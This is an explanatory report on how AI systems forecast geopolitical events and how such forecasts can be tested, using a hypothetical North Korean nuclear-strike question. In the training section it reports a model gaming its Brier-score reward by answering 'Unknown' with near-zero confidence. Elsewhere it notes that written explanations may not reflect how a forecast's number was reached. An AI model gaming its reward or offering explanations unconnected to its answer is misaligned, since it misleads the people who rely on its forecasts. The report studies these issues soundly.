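| Average of ten forecasts | One forecast | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor with its own searches | One forecast | 0.1199 | 0.1125 |
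| Correction for hedging | No correction | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

The correction for hedging helped most with forecasts that began between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. It can barely improve the score of a forecast that starts at 3%, so the result in the table is poor evidence that 0.24% is the better number for North Korea. The correction also may not suit newer models. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to their GPT-5.1 system, the Brier score got 1.7% worse.

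### Training on questions with known answers

Most of the systems that have done well in forecasting tournaments combine an ordinary language model with specialised information-gathering, according to *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by Mantic for Thinking Machines. Developers have also begun to train the models themselves to forecast. They use questions whose answers became known only after the model's existing training data ends, so that the model can't have memorised them.

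Chandak and colleagues built their training set from 248,321 news articles. One model wrote up to three questions from each, producing 744,963 candidates. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. Over 40% of the questions it then selected contained the answer in their text, so it rewrote or discarded those. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained. When the researchers trained a model on the uncleaned questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

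During training, the model reads a question along with news from before the outcome and produces several forecasts. A program scores each forecast against what happened. Training then adjusts the model to reason more as it did for the better forecasts and less as it did for the worse ones. In one version, described in Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, the model makes 32 forecasts per question and goes through a set of 1,024 questions twice. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fairly small model trained in this general way could match or beat much larger ones.

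The scoring rule influences what the model learns. Chandak and colleagues mostly used questions that asked for a name or a place, and the model had to give its best answer and the probability that the answer was right. When they based the reward only on the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct answer given with low confidence added very little to the reward. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%. For yes-or-no questions, they used the Brier score alone.

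The score used in training gives a model little training on very unlikely events. If the true risk of a North Korean nuclear attack is 0.3% a month, a model that always answers 3% will score on average only 0.0007 worse than one that answers correctly. That tenfold error matters a great deal to an official, but training barely corrects it. No training question has ever resolved with such an attack either, so the model must apply what it learned from questions about elections, ceasefires and appointments.

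News published after the event can also spoil the training. Alur and colleagues asked a search service for a company's share price with a cut-off date in July 2024, and it returned the price from July 2025. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. Chandak and colleagues used a fixed news archive instead of live search, and cut off the articles a month before each question resolved. Supplying these articles still raised accuracy by 9% to 18%.

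Developers can also learn from old questions without retraining the model. The Hindustan Times describes start-ups that give their systems a snapshot of past data, change the instructions and run the same question again.

### Models that count violence

The designers of statistical conflict models fix in advance what the models predict, so nobody writes a new question for each forecast. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, CAST predicts the number of events in every country and province in three categories: battles, explosions and other remote violence, and violence against civilians. It gives a separate number for each of the next six four-week periods, and ACLED publishes new predictions every week.

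VIEWS covers a longer range and predicts deaths. An older version, described in *The ViEWS2020 model*, gave the probability that at least 25 people would die in battle in a given country and month, up to 36 months ahead. It also divided the map into squares about 55 kilometres across and gave the chance of at least one death in each. It made separate predictions for fighting that involved a state, fighting between other armed groups, and one-sided violence against civilians.

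Neither output matches the official's question. A nuclear strike that killed 100,000 people in Seoul would push one country over the 25-death threshold for one month, and so would a border battle that killed 30. In CAST, the strike would probably add a single event to the count of explosions and remote violence.

Event-count models could still help estimate the chance of an exchange of fire, the first stage of the chain, though they are weak at predicting new conflicts. They use the same definitions each time, so changes in wording can't explain a rise in their forecasts. An AI forecasting system can use a new threat or a leaked war plan as soon as someone reports it, whereas an event-count model can use it only if its designers gave it a suitable input.

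### Why the explanation may not explain the number

An AI forecast usually comes with a few paragraphs of reasons, which the Hindustan Times notes helps to persuade decision-makers. But the system may not have used those reasons to arrive at the probability.

In a system with several agents, the final figure may be one that no agent argued for. Each of the ten agents gave reasons for its own estimate, and none estimated 0.24%. That figure came from averaging the ten estimates and applying an exponent. A summary of the agents' arguments could sound just as convincing if the final figure were 3%.

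Yuan and colleagues instruct GPT-5.1 to give the probability first and the reasoning after it. A language model writes from beginning to end, so if it follows that order, it gives the number before the visible explanation, though it may have done hidden reasoning first. Their second model, which makes the forecasts consistent, writes no explanation. The researchers ask it for "yes" or "no" and calculate the forecast from how likely it is to produce each word.

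Written reasons can still be useful as evidence. When Yuan and colleagues removed the first system's reasoning from what the second model read, the second model's Brier score improved by 2.7% instead of 9.3%. So the reasoning contained information that the probabilities alone did not, even though it was not a record of how the second model reached its answer.

The official's staff can test an explanation by changing the evidence. If the explanation is that the forecast rose because North Korea dispersed its missile launchers, they can remove every article about the dispersal and run the system several more times. If the average forecast stays near 3%, the dispersal was probably not the reason.

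### What secret intelligence could add

The systems described here work from public information, and an intelligence agency could give them much more. How much a secret report should change the forecast depends on how often similar reports appear when no attack is coming:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence before an attack ÷ chance of seeing it in an ordinary month)

For a forecast to rise from 0.3% to 3%, the evidence must be about ten times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary month. Suppose a satellite shows crews moving warheads to missile bases. If crews would do this before 90% of attacks and do it in 9% of ordinary months, the forecast rises to about 3%. If they exercise so often that they do it in 45% of ordinary months, the forecast rises only to 0.6%.

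Newspapers rarely report how often warheads move in quiet months. An agency with years of satellite pictures and intercepted messages might know, and that record of routine movements could help a forecaster more than one alarming report. The 90% would still be a guess, even for the agency, because nobody has watched North Korea prepare a real nuclear attack.

Intelligence about Kim's orders and private conversations could make the third stage more precise. But armies write plans for many wars they never fight, so even a written plan for a nuclear attack wouldn't settle what Kim would do.

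Secret reports would also differ from the kind of material the system's developers trained and tested it on. Analysts would choose which reports to include and might pick the frightening ones. The system might give an unreliable informant's claim as much weight as a news agency's report. Before relying on such a system, an agency could test it by supplying the agency's archived reports up to a series of past dates and comparing the forecasts with what followed. That would work for North Korean missile launches, which happen often enough to provide a useful number of cases.

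## How accurate AI forecasts have been so far

In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters easily beat the best AI systems. By summer 2026, the difference between the two was too small to measure. The evidence comes mainly from three public competitions: FutureEval, ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. Most of their questions concern elections, prices, company news and similar topics over the next few weeks or months, so officials can only partly rely on a good result when deciding whether to believe a forecast about North Korea.

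### Bots against professionals

FutureEval, run by Metaculus, comes closest to a direct contest between AI and human forecasters. Developers enter AI forecasting systems, called bots, and ten of Metaculus's "Pro Forecasters", who have excellent records, answer some of the same questions. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that no bot could make the team through luck on those 99, and compared the team's combined forecasts with the Pros'.

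For yes-or-no questions, the head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros' probability. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros had given the true outcome 50%, the bots would typically have given it about 41% at a score of −20 and 49.5% at a score of −1.

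Metaculus has published 95% confidence intervals for the first five seasons. The summer 2026 result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The summer 2026 interval below is a rough calculation from the result's p-value.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
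| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros in the first year. They then closed nearly the whole gap sometime between mid-2025 and early 2026, but the exact timing is unknown because the two groups had no matches in that period.

In spring, the Pros were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but when the bots were more accurate, it was often by a larger margin. The Pros did better on the 63 yes-or-no questions, the type the official has asked, and the bots did better on the 21 with numeric answers. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small groups of questions.

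The near-draw was also the result of a team of ten strong bots. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, and nine of the ten Pros outranked every individual bot. By summer, only four Pros did. When Wilson combined all 274 summer bots, they scored −12.08, about as badly as the top bots had in 2024. An agency that buys a single system therefore needs that system's own record, because the best ten bots could match the professionals while the system it bought does much worse.

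### Why a near-draw is not a tie

The summer gap of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equally accurate. A test can show no clear difference because none exists or because there were too few questions to detect one.

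In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bots scored −8.9 against the Pros. The confidence interval just included zero, so the difference was not statistically significant. Treating that result as a tie would have been misleading, since the Pros clearly won the next two seasons.

To show that two teams are practically equal, a researcher has to decide beforehand the largest gap that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. The spring result would just pass with a limit of five points but fail with a limit of three, and the summer result would fail with either. The summer average is closer to zero than the spring average but less precise. The change between the two seasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

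Metaculus had 99 shared questions. Judging by how much scores varied in spring, it would need roughly 650 to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of two points.

### ForecastBench and its missing humans

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses far more questions. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, some of the questions come from prediction markets and a program generates the rest from databases, including ACLED's records of political violence. All of them are about future events, so no model can have memorised the answers.

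The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, ranks a system from Cassi AI as the best AI system. Its one-sided p-value against the superforecasters was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, Cassi's system would trail by at least this much 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which are too high to rule out equality but fit a small remaining human lead better than Cassi's does. The institute says the results are stronger evidence of parity than of an AI lead.

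The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts in 2024. They and the AI systems of 2026 answered different questions, so the institute adjusts statistically for how hard each set of questions was. It says this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In May, AI systems matched the superforecasters on questions generated from databases, where looking up many past figures gives a forecaster an advantage. The July result was more impressive because Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events.

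Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that some of the "market" questions were about whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster could answer both largely from sports and climate databases. Good Judgment also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, so that model may have been copying the market.

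Copying a good market price is a sensible way for an AI system to score well, but it would not help an official whose question has no market. If she asks whether North Korea will move warheads to a particular base by Friday, the system has to produce its own estimate, and a score earned partly by copying would overstate how good that estimate is.

### How an AI won the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, the Hindustan Times reports. Earlier in the summer, Metaculus users had put the chance of any bot winning at 15%.

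The Cup adds up points across questions and over time, so the forecasters who are closest to the truth for longest score the most. The autumn edition adds new questions every week (Metaculus, 2026). Suppose a woman with a full-time job averages 12 points on the 35 questions she has time for, and a bot averages 10 points on all 50. The bot wins by 500 points to 420, even though she forecasts better on the questions she answers.

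Frequent updating has a similar effect. If a court ruling practically settles a 60-day question on the tenth day, a bot that checks the news every hour can be nearly right for the remaining 50 days, while a person who notices the ruling a week later can be nearly right for only 43. Bots can also follow sources that few people would. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, says its system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government PDFs for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

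FutureEval's main bot ranking also uses total points, which reward answering more questions, because a bot that answers only a few can get a high average by luck. In spring, two bots with averages good enough for the top five finished 21st and 41st because they had answered too few questions. But a total depends on both the quality of the forecasts and the number of questions answered, and a program can answer far more questions than a person.

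The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, either. De Neufville compares such Cup results to exhibition matches. The official may still care about them, since she might want to buy an AI that watches 50 countries all night. But they are weaker evidence on whether she should believe it over a superforecaster who has spent a week on North Korea.

The same caution applies to betting profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Luck alone can't easily explain that. But Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that much of the advantage comes from searching hundreds of markets for mispriced bets before anyone else finds them. Successes are also more likely to be reported, because people whose bots lost money are less likely to tell a journalist.

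### When the model already knows the answer

These competitions are slow because they have to wait for events to happen. Developers can get thousands of results within hours by asking about past events instead, but the test is worthless if the model has access to the outcomes. For example, a model trained on news from March 2026 could answer from that news if asked to "forecast", as of January, whether the United States would strike Iran.

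Alur and colleagues found that search results can leak later news. Training data can leak it too, and this is harder to detect. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research showing that a model instructed to answer as if an outcome were not in its training data does not behave like a model trained without that information. Removing exact copies of the test questions doesn't solve the problem either, because the training data may contain the same facts in other words or in another language.

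The usual remedy is to test models only on events after their training data ends, but this can go wrong. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search. They treated questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as safe. But they list the training data for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as ending in January 2026, so it could have seen some of the answers.

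There was little sign that memory helped much overall. The four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 on the later questions and slightly worse scores, 0.196 to 0.220, on the older ones, though the older questions may have been harder. Without search, the models did only a little better on the later questions than a forecaster who gave each one a probability equal to the overall share of "yes" answers, who would have scored about 0.216.

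A company that shows an official its successful "forecasts" of past crises should be able to say when its model's training data ended and which articles the system could read. Forecasts the company recorded before the events are much stronger evidence.

### Geopolitics on its own

Good overall results might hide poor forecasts on security questions. The spring FutureEval questions covered geopolitics and nuclear risk, but the comparison with the Pros combines these with sport, business and cryptocurrencies.

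The Polymarket test reports geopolitics separately, but the later group had only 34 such questions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on them, its best result in any category of reasonable size. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same 34, its worst. A newer version seems unlikely to have become twice as bad at geopolitics, and a few confident mistakes can produce that difference in so small a sample. Neither score measures how the models would do with a search tool.

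The early days of the 2026 Iran war provided a more realistic test. Li, Li and Zhou chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, including the first American and Israeli strikes, Qatar's halt to energy production and the appointment of a new supreme leader in Iran. For each moment, they gave several models only the news published up to then and asked them some of 42 questions whose answers later became clear. The war began after the models' training data ended.

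The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many actors. Missile stocks, shipping routes and oil supplies limit what can happen next, and there is plenty of public information about them. Signals between governments are harder to interpret because a threat may be a bluff, and a leader whose predecessor has just been killed in an air strike may not yet control the people who carry out his orders. The models first predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly, then shifted towards predicting a longer war as more news came in.

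A crisis over North Korea would largely involve signals of this kind. An official might reasonably trust a system's estimate of how a blockade would affect North Korean fuel supplies more than its estimate of how Kim would respond.

But this study is not conclusive evidence of how well the models forecast wars, and Li and colleagues say they did not intend it as a forecasting benchmark. The war was still going on when they wrote, so some answers were "not yet" rather than "no". The 42 questions are also not independent tests, because they are all about one war. A model that wrongly expects a quick ceasefire will probably also be wrong about oil prices, evacuations and which countries join in.

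### Wars that have not started

Forecasting how a war will develop is different from forecasting that one will begin. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme has called the public conflict models unreliable on new wars. His is one user's view, and it concerns statistical models rather than the language-model systems in these competitions. Still, he has to act on such forecasts, and there is good reason to expect the problem he describes.

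In a country with an active war, last month's violence is a strong guide to next month's. In peaceful countries, wars start so rarely that a model can nearly always be right by always forecasting peace. If two out of 150 peaceful countries will be at war within six months, a model that forecasts peace for all of them will be right 98.7% of the time, but it will be useless because it will miss both.

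A more sensitive model misses fewer conflicts but gives more false alarms. Suppose it gives a warning for both of those countries, and also for 5% of the 148 that stay at peace. It would be remarkably good by the standards of the field, since it missed neither country, but only two of its roughly nine warnings would be right. An embassy that evacuated its staff after every warning would soon start ignoring them.

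Language models may do better than event counts here, since they can use the latest news. In the Iran study, some models anticipated escalation before the fighting began. But the first of the study's 11 moments was 27 February, the day before the strikes, when the news was already full of warning signs. To help a government prepare, a system would need to detect the danger weeks earlier, without raising false alarms in the many crises that never escalate. A North Korean nuclear attack is even harder to forecast, because there are no past North Korean nuclear attacks to check the forecasts against.

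### Longer forecasts and "what if" questions

Most results so far cover short periods. The Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions that have resolved are disproportionately those with the shortest horizons. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can grade a five-year forecast made in 2026 until 2031.

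People also forecast less accurately the further ahead they look. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. There is no equivalent figure for AI systems yet. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead. His employer sells AI forecasts, so he has little reason to overstate human ability, but the Hindustan Times notes that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test his view properly.

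The official's 30-day forecast falls within the range that the competitions test, but a forecast of whether North Korea will use a nuclear weapon by 2035, which might guide spending on missile defence, falls outside it.

She may also want a conditional forecast, such as the chance of an attack if the United States sends another aircraft carrier. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* by Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

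Even an accurate conditional forecast might not show whether sending the carrier would make an attack more or less likely. The United States is more likely to send a carrier when it already fears an attack, so attacks could be more common after carriers sail even if the carriers prevent some of them. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study the difference between what follows a decision and what the decision causes. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens, which they can't do with a real crisis on the Korean peninsula.

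### Is there a ceiling?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. In a passage that Alexander quotes, they argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", because the events themselves are partly random, and that skilled humans are already near the limit of possible accuracy.

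Some limits on forecasting accuracy apply to people and AI alike. Weather forecasts become little better than chance about 15 days ahead because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow quickly. A war might likewise depend on something as small as a sentry's nerves or how well a minister slept. If an event has a 30% chance of happening and no available information could improve on that estimate, the best possible average Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

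It is much harder to show that humans have already reached the limit. It rained on 30% of the occasions Brier's forecaster predicted, but because he knew something about the weather, he scored less than half the 0.21 he would have got by forecasting a 30% chance every time. Someone without that knowledge would have mistaken part of their own ignorance for randomness. An AI that reads every provincial newspaper in a region could reduce error in the same way, unless nobody has written down the missing facts.

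Alexander expects AI forecasting to keep improving at its recent rate. In July 2026 he estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 on a Metaculus scale, compared with 36 for the Pros, and were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would catch up in about six months and be well ahead by mid-2027. His estimate included a bonus for the search tools and instructions that developers add to a model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that these additions are worth around nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander noted that this figure was already old and that several people in the field thought it too low.

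Extrapolating past trends has predicted AI's progress in forecasting fairly well so far. In February, Metaculus (2026) published projections that AI could overtake the crowd on its site by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. By Alexander's reading, standard models were still only approaching the crowd in May. Specialised bots came close to the Pros in the spring tournament, more than a year before the date projected for overtaking them.

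The 2026 results are strong evidence against the view that language models can't forecast as well as skilled people over short periods. De Neufville held that view about social and political questions in 2025, but has since changed his mind. Near-equality at this stage would be expected under both Alexander's trend and Kapoor and Narayanan's ceiling, so it can't show which is right. The tiny change between spring and summer can't show this either, because it would fit both a slow climb and a halt.

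Alexander expects a good indication by mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later. Agreement may take longer, because Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is about geopolitics, while the competitions mix many subjects, and they set no numerical threshold for "meaningfully outperform." Human forecasting is also changing, because top forecasters already use AI for research. Riviere consults Mantic's system as he would another professional. If he and the system together beat the system alone, people will still be contributing something, even if no forecaster could beat it unaided.

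A fair test would compare AI systems with human teams on several hundred geopolitical questions. The human teams would have a clearly defined set of tools, and the winning margin would be fixed in advance. Results for wars that began during the test would be reported separately from results for wars that continued, because the AI could win on the full set of questions and still miss the new wars.

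## Why a nuclear-strike forecast cannot be checked by its results, and what can be tested instead

Competitions with hundreds of questions can show how well an AI system forecasts elections and ceasefires. But North Korea has never launched a nuclear attack, so competitions can't show whether the official should put the chance of one at 3% or 0.3%. She would probably have to wait about nine years for events to show which figure is right. Her staff could run other tests much sooner, but none of them would check the forecast itself.

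### Waiting for results

Suppose the official has two systems. Every month, one gives a 3% chance of an attack and the other gives 0.3%. A month without an attack is slightly better news for the 0.3% system, which gave that outcome a 99.7% chance, against 97% from its rival. After n quiet months:

odds in favour of 0.3% over 3% = starting odds × (0.997 ÷ 0.97)ⁿ

Each quiet month multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.3% figure by only 1.028. If she starts out thinking the two figures are equally likely, one quiet month raises her confidence in 0.3% from 50% to 50.7%, and a quiet year raises it to 58%. The odds reach 20 to 1 after about 109 quiet months. By then the developers will have replaced both systems several times, so the result will apply only to discontinued versions.

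An attack would multiply the odds in favour of the 3% system by ten, enough to offset the evidence from about 84 quiet months, but it would come too late to help her.

Even after the forecast period ends, the outcome is weak evidence of how good a nuclear-strike forecast was. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Lugar Survey of 2005, in which 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. No attack occurred. A forecast of 2% would have given that outcome a 98% chance, compared with 80% for the median forecast, so the outcome favours 2% over 20% by only about 1.2 to 1.

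The roughly 240 months without a nuclear strike since North Korea's first nuclear test are some evidence that the usual monthly risk is below about 1.2%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same figure: when an event has not happened in n periods, its risk per period is probably below three divided by n.

But that calculation assumes the same risk in every month, and the official's system rates this month as much more dangerous than usual. Suppose that five of the 240 months were as tense as this one and that each carried a 3% risk of an attack. The chance of all five passing without an attack would be 86%. Even if the risk were 10% in each, the chance would be 59%. To rule out a 3% risk in tense months by the same standard, she would need about 100 tense months without an attack.

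### Why the usual scores barely register the difference

In a month without a nuclear strike, the system that forecast a 3% chance of one has a Brier score only about 0.0009 worse than the system that forecast 0.3%. Forecasting 61% instead of 60% for an ordinary event that then happens improves the score on that question by 0.0079, about nine times as much. A developer who wants to rank higher will therefore work on the ordinary questions.

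*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions whose answers are as uncertain as a coin toss and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses scores about 0.125, while giving the base rate every time would score about 0.149. Another forecaster with no insight into the rare events could also score 0.125 by making well-calibrated forecasts of about 72% and 28% on the coin-toss questions.

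A logarithmic score, such as FutureEval's, penalizes the tenfold error more visibly, but it can't shorten the wait, because the monthly gap between the two systems' scores is only the logarithm of 0.997 ÷ 0.97. It also creates a problem when the answer key contains mistakes, because forecasters can then score better by avoiding very low probabilities, as *Pitfalls* shows. If 1% of the answers are wrong, for example, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a true risk of 0.3% is about 1.3%. A system trained on those answers would learn to overstate the risk of such rare events fourfold.

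### How often an alarm would be right

Some offices want an alarm more than a probability, so they might treat any forecast above a chosen level as a warning. Suppose the warning comes in 90% of the months in which North Korea is about to attack and in only 1% of other months. If b is the share of months in which an attack is coming, then:

share of warnings that are right = 0.9b ÷ (0.9b + 0.01(1 − b))

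At a base rate of 0.3%, there would be 300 such months in every 100,000. The system would catch 270 of them and give 997 false alarms, so about 21% of its warnings would be right. At a base rate of 0.03%, it would catch 27 of 30 and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only 2.6% of its warnings would be right. North Korea's quiet record is compatible with both base rates.

A system with a 1% false-alarm rate gives a needless warning only about once every eight years. For half its warnings to be right, it could give a false alarm only about once in 30 years if the base rate is 0.3%, or once in 300 years if the base rate is 0.03%.

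A developer could try to measure the false-alarm rate by running the system on the 240 quiet months. If it gave two false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%. At a base rate of 0.3%, the share of warnings that are right would be 73% at the low end of that range and 8% at the high end. The 90% detection rate cannot be measured at all, because there are no months before a North Korean attack to test the system on. Anyone who quotes such a figure has assumed it or taken it from some other kind of event.

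A warning that is right 21% of the time would still be alarming, because that is about seventy times the base rate. The response it would justify depends on the harm of acting and the harm of being wrong.

### How far the experts disagree

If results can't show whether the AI's forecast is accurate, the official might compare it with forecasts from human experts. Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey of this kind in spring and summer 2024, for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It included 110 people with professional experience in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, and the typical participant spent nine hours on it. The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period before 2045.

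The table gives the median answers, with the range covering the middle half of each group in brackets.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% (1–18.5%) | 1% (0.15–2.3%) |
| Any state deliberately detonates a nuclear weapon by 2030, other than in a test | 1% (0.1–10%) | 0.5% (0.1–2%) |
| A state does so because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% (0.1–10%) | 0.1% (0.01–0.5%) |
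| Fighting between North and South Korea kills over 500 people in a year by 2030 | 8% (4.5–21.3%) | 3.3% (2–5.3%) |
| Fighting between North Korea and the United States does so | 4% (1–12.5%) | 2% (1–4%) |

The experts' 1% estimate for a deliberate detonation covers the whole world for almost six years, or about 0.015% a month. The official's system put the risk from North Korea alone at 0.3% a month before there were any alarming signs, about twenty times as much. Even the 75th-percentile expert estimate, 10%, works out to only about 0.15% a month worldwide. The survey is over two years old and its estimates average calm months with tense ones, so it can't show that a forecast for one bad month is wrong. But it gives the official a good reason to ask why the system's figure for an ordinary month was so high.

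In the middle half of the experts' answers on deliberate detonation, the highest is a hundred times the lowest, so expert opinion is hardly a fixed standard either.

Kwong and colleagues found much wider disagreement when they asked about particular crises. Over three workshops in 2024, 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters studied scenarios set in 2029. In one, the United States prepares to store nuclear warheads at an air base in South Korea. North Korea fires on allied aircraft, the allies destroy the missile battery and kill 12 soldiers, and North Korean missiles then kill 13 people at the base. For each scenario, participants estimated the chance of escalation through five stages: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on an American state.

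For one of the Chinese scenarios, the participants' estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Kwong and colleagues illustrated the gap with a crisis that starts afresh every second. By one participant's estimate, war would follow after an average of eleven seconds, and by another's it would take more than 2,000 times the present age of the universe. Some of the difference is meaningless, since anyone who writes down one in ten billion really means "never". But the spread was so large that the researchers could not tell whether the North Korean scenarios were more dangerous than the Russian or Chinese ones.

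Individual participants were also too certain, given how much they disagreed with each other. On average, their figures implied a 70–75% chance that an all-out war, if it happened, would follow the path they considered most likely out of sixteen. Yet in every scenario, participants named at least five different paths as the most likely. In one North Korean scenario, one participant was almost sure that such a war would go directly from the initial crisis to strikes on an American state, while another was certain it would escalate through every step in order.

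Williams and colleagues used reciprocal scoring, which ranks people by how well they predict other people's forecasts, to try to find out whose judgement deserved more weight without waiting for 2045. The experts who were worst at predicting the experts' median forecast for a nuclear catastrophe gave a median risk of 25%, compared with 2% for those who were best at it, which might suggest ignoring the most worried experts. However, experts who were good at predicting their colleagues' forecasts for events before 2030 tended to give higher risks of catastrophe, which suggests the opposite. Results from questions that did resolve give the method some support, but here it may mainly measure how well people know their profession.

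### Scoring the steps on the way

An office can score forecasts of events that can occur without a nuclear attack, such as North Korean missile launches, border shootings and nuclear alerts. For this reason, Williams and colleagues included some questions that resolve in 2026. Kwong and colleagues single out nuclear alerts as relatively well understood, because several states have raised their alert levels in past crises. Alerts may also come early. The workshop estimates implied a 40–45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died after the initial clash by the time an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert.

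Good scores on such questions would show that the system follows North Korean affairs competently, and the questions could expose a system that treats every threat as a prelude to war. But good scores would not show that the system can predict a decision to use a nuclear weapon. The four-stage chain that produced 3% included a 50% chance that Kim orders a nuclear attack once a war threatens his rule. If another system puts that chance at 5% and agrees on the other stages, its answer is 0.3%. Even years of excellent forecasts about shooting incidents would not show which system's answer is closer to the truth.

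James Acton, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, had for years asked conference audiences to forecast North Korean nuclear tests, but he wrote in an essay for Metaculus that forecasting actual use seemed fundamentally different to him. The survey gives his view some support, because the median participant would not have changed their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe on learning that North Korea would carry out another test. A system could be excellent at predicting tests and still have almost no ability to predict attacks.

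An office can also test whether the system's 3% forecasts are accurate in general. It could collect events to which the system gives a 3% chance, such as a coup in one country, a minister's arrest in another and a border closure in a third. If none of 109 such events happens, the odds are again about 20 to 1 that the real risk of such events is nearer 0.3%, and the office learns this in a month instead of nine years. The events have to be unrelated, unlike the questions in the Iran war study.

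This is probably the most useful single test an office could run, since it catches a system that gives 3% for anything very unlikely. It can't show that the system is right about nuclear weapons, because coups and arrests, unlike nuclear strikes, have base rates and thousands of past cases in the system's training data.

### Checking that the probabilities fit together

Logical checks need no results at all. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by how much a bettor could win from it. If a system gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a bettor can sell it a one-dollar contract on each for $1.20 in total and pay out at most a dollar. For an event to which the system gives probability p, and its opposite, to which it gives q, their measure is:

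violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The score is zero when p and q, the probabilities a system gives for an event happening and not happening, add up to 1. In the paper, a score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, which is about what a system gets for answering 50% and 60%. A system that gave 3% for a North Korean attack and 99.7% for no attack would score 0.014 and fail. One that gave 3% and 99% would score 0.005 and pass, even though its two answers put the risk of an attack at 3% and at 1%. An office should therefore set a stricter limit for very rare events.

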